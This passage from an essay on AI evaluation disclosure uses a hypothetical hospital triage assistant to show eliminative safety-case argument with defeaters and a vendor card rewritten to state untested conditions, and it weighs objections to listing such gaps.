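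At the hospital, a nurse might ask what happens when a toddler arrives at night, and the brief would then require results on small children with each of the two models. The board could then compare the vendor's card with the brief. Language models checking medical notes also did better when they started from a list. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models could help gather what an organisation has already written down, but they think that finding out about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people.

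The rail company is hypothetical, so the example shows how the process would work but not that it finds more gaps than an ordinary meeting would. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the expertise to run the process. It also depends on internal records, such as process maps and incident logs, which are often incomplete or out of date.

### A safety case made of doubts

An ordinary safety case starts with a claim and gathers support for it, which Leveson thought would encourage confirmation bias. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an alternative called *eliminative argumentation*. The writer of the safety case lists reasons to doubt a claim, called *defeaters*, and tries to eliminate them one at a time. A rebutting defeater is a way the claim could be false, an undermining defeater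 is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even from good evidence.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that for at least 95% of children under five with a fever, the assistant will choose a level at least as urgent as a senior nurse would.

The hospital first asks how the claim could be false. The assistant might underrate the urgency of these children's cases in general, or only when the general model is answering. To test the first possibility, the hospital runs 300 past visits through the assistant, which assigns a high enough urgency level in 294 of them (98%).

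The hospital then looks for problems with that evidence. The nurse who set the reference levels might have seen the assistant's answers, or the vendor might have updated the assistant since the test. Finally, the hospital asks whether a good result on these 300 visits supports a claim about future ones. The result might have been due to chance, and all the visits took place in summer, when children get different infections than at other times of year.

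| Doubt | Type | What the hospital knows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant underrates these children | Rebutting | Its level was urgent enough in 294 of 300 visits | Eliminated for the conditions tested |
| The general model underrates them | Rebutting | The specialised model answered every case | Open |
| The nurse saw the assistant's answers | Undermining | She chose the levels before the hospital had the assistant | Eliminated |
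| An update has changed the assistant | Undermining | The logs show the same version | Eliminated |
| The sample was lucky | Undercutting | The true rate is probably between 96% and 99% | Eliminated |
| Winter patients are different | Undercutting | The test included none | Open |

Goodenough and colleagues would write the result as 4\|6, meaning the hospital has eliminated four of six doubts. It doesn't mean the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true. The open rows are more useful than the count. The board could narrow its claim to summer visits that the specialised model handles, and repeat the test in January before extending the claim.

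The count can also mislead. A hospital that never thought of the general model would list five doubts and score 4\|5, which looks better even though the hospital did the same work. Splitting one easily answered doubt into three would improve the result too. The method reverses the aim of a safety case, but it still relies on the author's imagination. Its supporters have mainly offered worked examples rather than trials with reviewers. An open doubt protects nobody if the people who sign the document ignore it, as happened with hazard H73 on the Nimrod.

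### The vendor's description, rewritten

The vendor could make the board's work easier by stating the gaps itself. Suppose its original card includes this description:

> The assistant uses a specialised medical model to give emergency nurses fast, reliable urgency levels. In a test on 4,000 visits, it chose the same level as a senior nurse 92% of the time. It follows your triage protocol and works with your records system.

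The figure is correct, and a reader would have no obvious reason to question the rest. The following version, again with invented details, states its limits.

| Topic | The vendor's statement | Who could confirm it or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | We tested version 2.3 in March. You would receive version 2.5. | The vendor, from its release records |
| Configuration | The specialised medical model answered every test case. In normal use, a general model takes over when the specialised one is unavailable. | The vendor, from its logs |
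| Conditions tested | We used 4,000 past visits by adults to one hospital and followed that hospital's protocol. | The vendor and the test hospital |
| Result | The assistant chose the same level as one senior nurse in 92% of visits. We didn't count how often its level was too low. | The vendor, by recounting |
| Not examined | Patients under sixteen | Nobody yet, but a trial with children would show it |
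| Not examined | The general model | The vendor, by repeating the test with the specialised model off |
| Not examined | Your protocol and your patients | Your hospital, with a trial on its own past visits |
| Not known to us | Whether the language model learned from any of the test cases | Possibly the model developer |

The 92% hasn't changed, but the board can now see which of its patients the figure covers. The original figure also counted every disagreement the same way. Rating a patient too urgent wastes staff time, while rating one too low can delay treatment the patient needs immediately.

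The last column lists an action the board can take on each gap. It can ask the vendor to recount the errors and test the general model, and it can keep the assistant away from children until somebody has run a trial. The final row separates what the vendor chose not to examine from what it had no means of knowing, so the board won't waste time pressing the vendor for an answer that only another company might have.

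The new version still doesn't mention the filters. It also doesn't cover what happens when a blank birth date appears in the records as 1 January 1900, perhaps because the vendor hasn't thought of that case.

### Objections to listing the gaps

A list of exclusions can look complete, and it may then reassure readers more than no list would. The 737 MAX data sheet, which listed many exceptions, probably had this effect. Adding a line for "other conditions not tested" is unlikely to solve the problem, since the students with the shortened car diagram had a similar line and made little use of it.

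It would help more if the hospital chose the rows. It could take the main patient groups from its own records and ask the vendor how many people from each were in the test. A zero next to "under five" would be hard to miss, even if the vendor had never considered small children. The board should also write its own list before it reads the vendor's, because reading a printed list may keep members from thinking of other items. Neither step guarantees that someone will think of the blank birth dates.

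Longer documents may also go unread. The rewritten description fits on a page only because the vendor selected what to include. It seems sensible to start with the gaps that affect many of the buyer's patients or could do serious harm. These belong next to the 92% rather than in an appendix. In the price-estimating experiments, the note that helped people with the unusual apartments also appeared beside the apartment it concerned. Specialists can get the longer list separately.

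The objection about the market is harder to answer. A vendor that admits it never tested its system on children may lose the sale to a competitor that also never did but doesn't mention it, because people who notice that information is missing sometimes assume the worst. The skin-lesion experiment is some evidence against this, since people who read about a weakness trusted the system no less than the others did. But they were members of the public rating predictions, and they had no competing product to buy.

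Buyers can reduce the penalty for admitting gaps by asking every vendor the same specific questions and treating a blank answer as worse than "not tested". A coalition of many governments is better placed to insist on this than a single hospital. Buyers could also write the answers into the contract, so that a vendor who invents a test takes a legal risk. Honest vendors would still lose some sales, sometimes rightly, because a children's hospital ought to prefer an assistant tested on children.
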